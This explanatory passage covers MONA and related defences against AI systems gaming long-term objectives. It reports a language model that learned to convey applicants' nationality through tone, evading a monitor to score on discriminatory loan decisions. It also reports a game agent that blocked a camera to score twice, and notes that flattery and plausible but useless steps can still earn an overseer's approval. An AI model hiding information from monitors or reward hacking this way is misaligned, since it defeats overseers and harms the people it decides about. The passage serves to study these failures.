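Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the action, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must not base the estimate on what happened afterwards.

In the news example, rᴵ is 0.5 for a balanced article and 0.4 for an angry one. An editor who dislikes the angry article might give it an approval of −0.3, which lowers its total to 0.1. If the editor doesn't know that angry articles turn readers into fans and gives both articles an approval of zero, the balanced one still scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4. Training never credits the angry article with the fans' later clicks, so the editor doesn't need to recognise a manipulative plan to keep training from rewarding it.

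One of the experiments used computer-generated loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality. It then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject the loan. It earned 1 point if its decision matched the records and lost 1 if it didn't. The researchers made the records so that the right answer agreed with the applicant's cash flow in 70 per cent of cases and with nationality in every case. The best average score without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a model that used it could score 1. A separate monitor penalised any rewritten application that alluded to nationality.

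With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to use the tone in its decision. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference. Both versions received the same rewards, but MONA did not credit the rewriting step with the success of the later decision.

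The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. When they once reversed the penalty by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, the model still conveyed it through tone.

This experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to take an early action that sets up a later reward, and that MONA can prevent this. It is only indirect evidence about models manipulating people, because the task had two steps and no human users. The model tested is also much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

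### What MONA costs and what it leaves to the overseer

A system trained with MONA will usually earn a lower measured score, by design. That was desirable in the loan task, where the extra points came from discrimination, but it would be a loss if a surprising strategy were a good one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

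The researchers prove that MONA can match the best possible policy if the overseer's approval is ideal. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the system will do at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation and a reward that measures the right thing. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

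MONA also leaves the overseer's judgement open to exploitation. It doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, such as a flattering answer that earns immediate approval, and it leaves a system with an incentive to persuade the overseer that an action is wise. A plausible but useless step can also earn approval. MONA doesn't rule out longer schemes either, since a system may stumble on one whose first step happens to score well. Farquhar and colleagues also cite the researcher Richard Ngo's concern that a model may learn to plan internally even when its training is short-sighted.

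The protection weakens if the overseer bases approval on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of a model and used its decision as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the fixed model responded to it. The news editor could make the same mistake by basing approval on later clicks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the angry article would score 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 5) = 5.04, against 5.00 for the balanced one, so the program would be planning ahead again.

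Farquhar and colleagues therefore object to hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators what a piece of advice led to. They would rather rely on foresight and improve the evaluation of each step. The disagreement depends largely on whether the outcome score can be trusted. In the shopping task, the chatbot couldn't change whether a television had the feature the customer needed. In the loan task, the outcome score rewarded discrimination, so showing the outcome to the overseer brought the problem back. Hindsight is safer when someone can check the result against facts the system can't influence than when the result is a person's continued use or approval.

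The simplest of MONA's experiments uses a small computer game, Camera Dropbox, in which a program earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the program learns to block the camera with a box and then score twice, while with MONA it learns to push in one box and stop. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the public code and confirmed this contrast. It also added learned approval signals to begin testing how far approval can depend on outcomes before MONA turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The replication makes a coding error or a lucky run a less likely explanation for the original result, but it provides little evidence about language models or people.

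### Gaming a measure without planning

A system can defeat the purpose of a long-term objective without planning at all, if people judge it by a surrogate measure. For example, a participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues cited notifications sent every seven days as a case of "metric gaming".

Suppose that in past tests, each extra percentage point of users active on day 7 was associated with an extra half point on day 60. The new notifications raise activity by 4 percentage points, but only on the days they go out. One of those days is day 7, so the company predicts a gain of 2 points on day 60. But the nearest notifications to day 60 go out on days 56 and 63, so day 60 gains nothing, and activity may fall if some people have turned notifications off. If the schedule had started on day 6, users would still have been sent eight notifications within 60 days, but the day-7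 measure would not have changed.

A program that compares notification schedules by their day-7 results will pick the one that starts sending on day 7, even if it has no model of the future. A product team whose bonus depends on the measure will do the same. In the past tests, people were presumably more active on day 7 because they had found the service useful, but the notifications raise activity that day even if people don't find it useful. MONA wouldn't prevent this kind of gaming by itself, because choosing a schedule is a single action. An overseer who read the schedule might well notice the problem.

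### Defences and their limits

Carroll and colleagues' penalty is the most direct defence against changing people's tastes. It adds two terms to the objective:

objective = engagement by current tastes + engagement by original tastes + engagement by "natural" tastes

The planning recommender then stayed much closer to what users had originally liked, but engagement measured by their current tastes fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. The researchers describe this drop as slight, but few companies would accept it willingly.

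The penalty also needs an estimate of tastes that nobody can observe. Carroll and colleagues predicted them with a model trained on simulated users' past choices. When they used its predictions to train a planning recommender without the penalty, the model estimated that recommender's combined score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so it could help a company choose between the two. But a company that set a minimum acceptable score might have approved the harmful, unpenalised one.

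A more basic difficulty is choosing which tastes to protect. People change for good reasons, and if a system were judged against a listener's original tastes, her discovering jazz would count against it. Random recommendations are also a doubtful standard, because they influence people too. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a system's incentive to change preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removal because it leaves people free to change their minds in response to evidence and good arguments. MONA is closer to removing the incentive, while Carroll and colleagues' penalty discourages change.

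Companies can also change the proxies. The company with the seven-day notifications could measure activity on several randomly chosen days, or keep one measure out of both training and launch decisions as an independent check. Changing a proxy works only if somebody notices that the old one has failed and can replace it before it does much harm. Adding a penalty to the reward for each newly discovered trick is also risky. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind the bacteria it cannot kill. The tricks that survive may be the ones the monitor can't detect.

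Long holdout tests can reveal effects that nobody predicted, but only if the company measures the right thing. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a holdout that measured engagement would have favoured the recommender that changed users' tastes most. A better test would borrow from Google's advertising studies. After several months, the company would show both groups the same varied set of items and compare what they chose, then ask whether they were happy with how their tastes had changed. Their answers would need careful interpretation, because the system may also have influenced whether they approve of the change.

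Keeping the groups separate is also difficult when an algorithm keeps learning. Sigerson and colleagues note that such an algorithm changes with the data it collects, even if no engineer alters it. If it learns from everyone, the treated users' behaviour can affect what the holdout group sees. Training separate versions on separate data avoids this, but the tested version may then behave differently from the one the company later launches. A year-long test can also show that a recommender has changed people's tastes for the worse only after the treated group has used it for a year.
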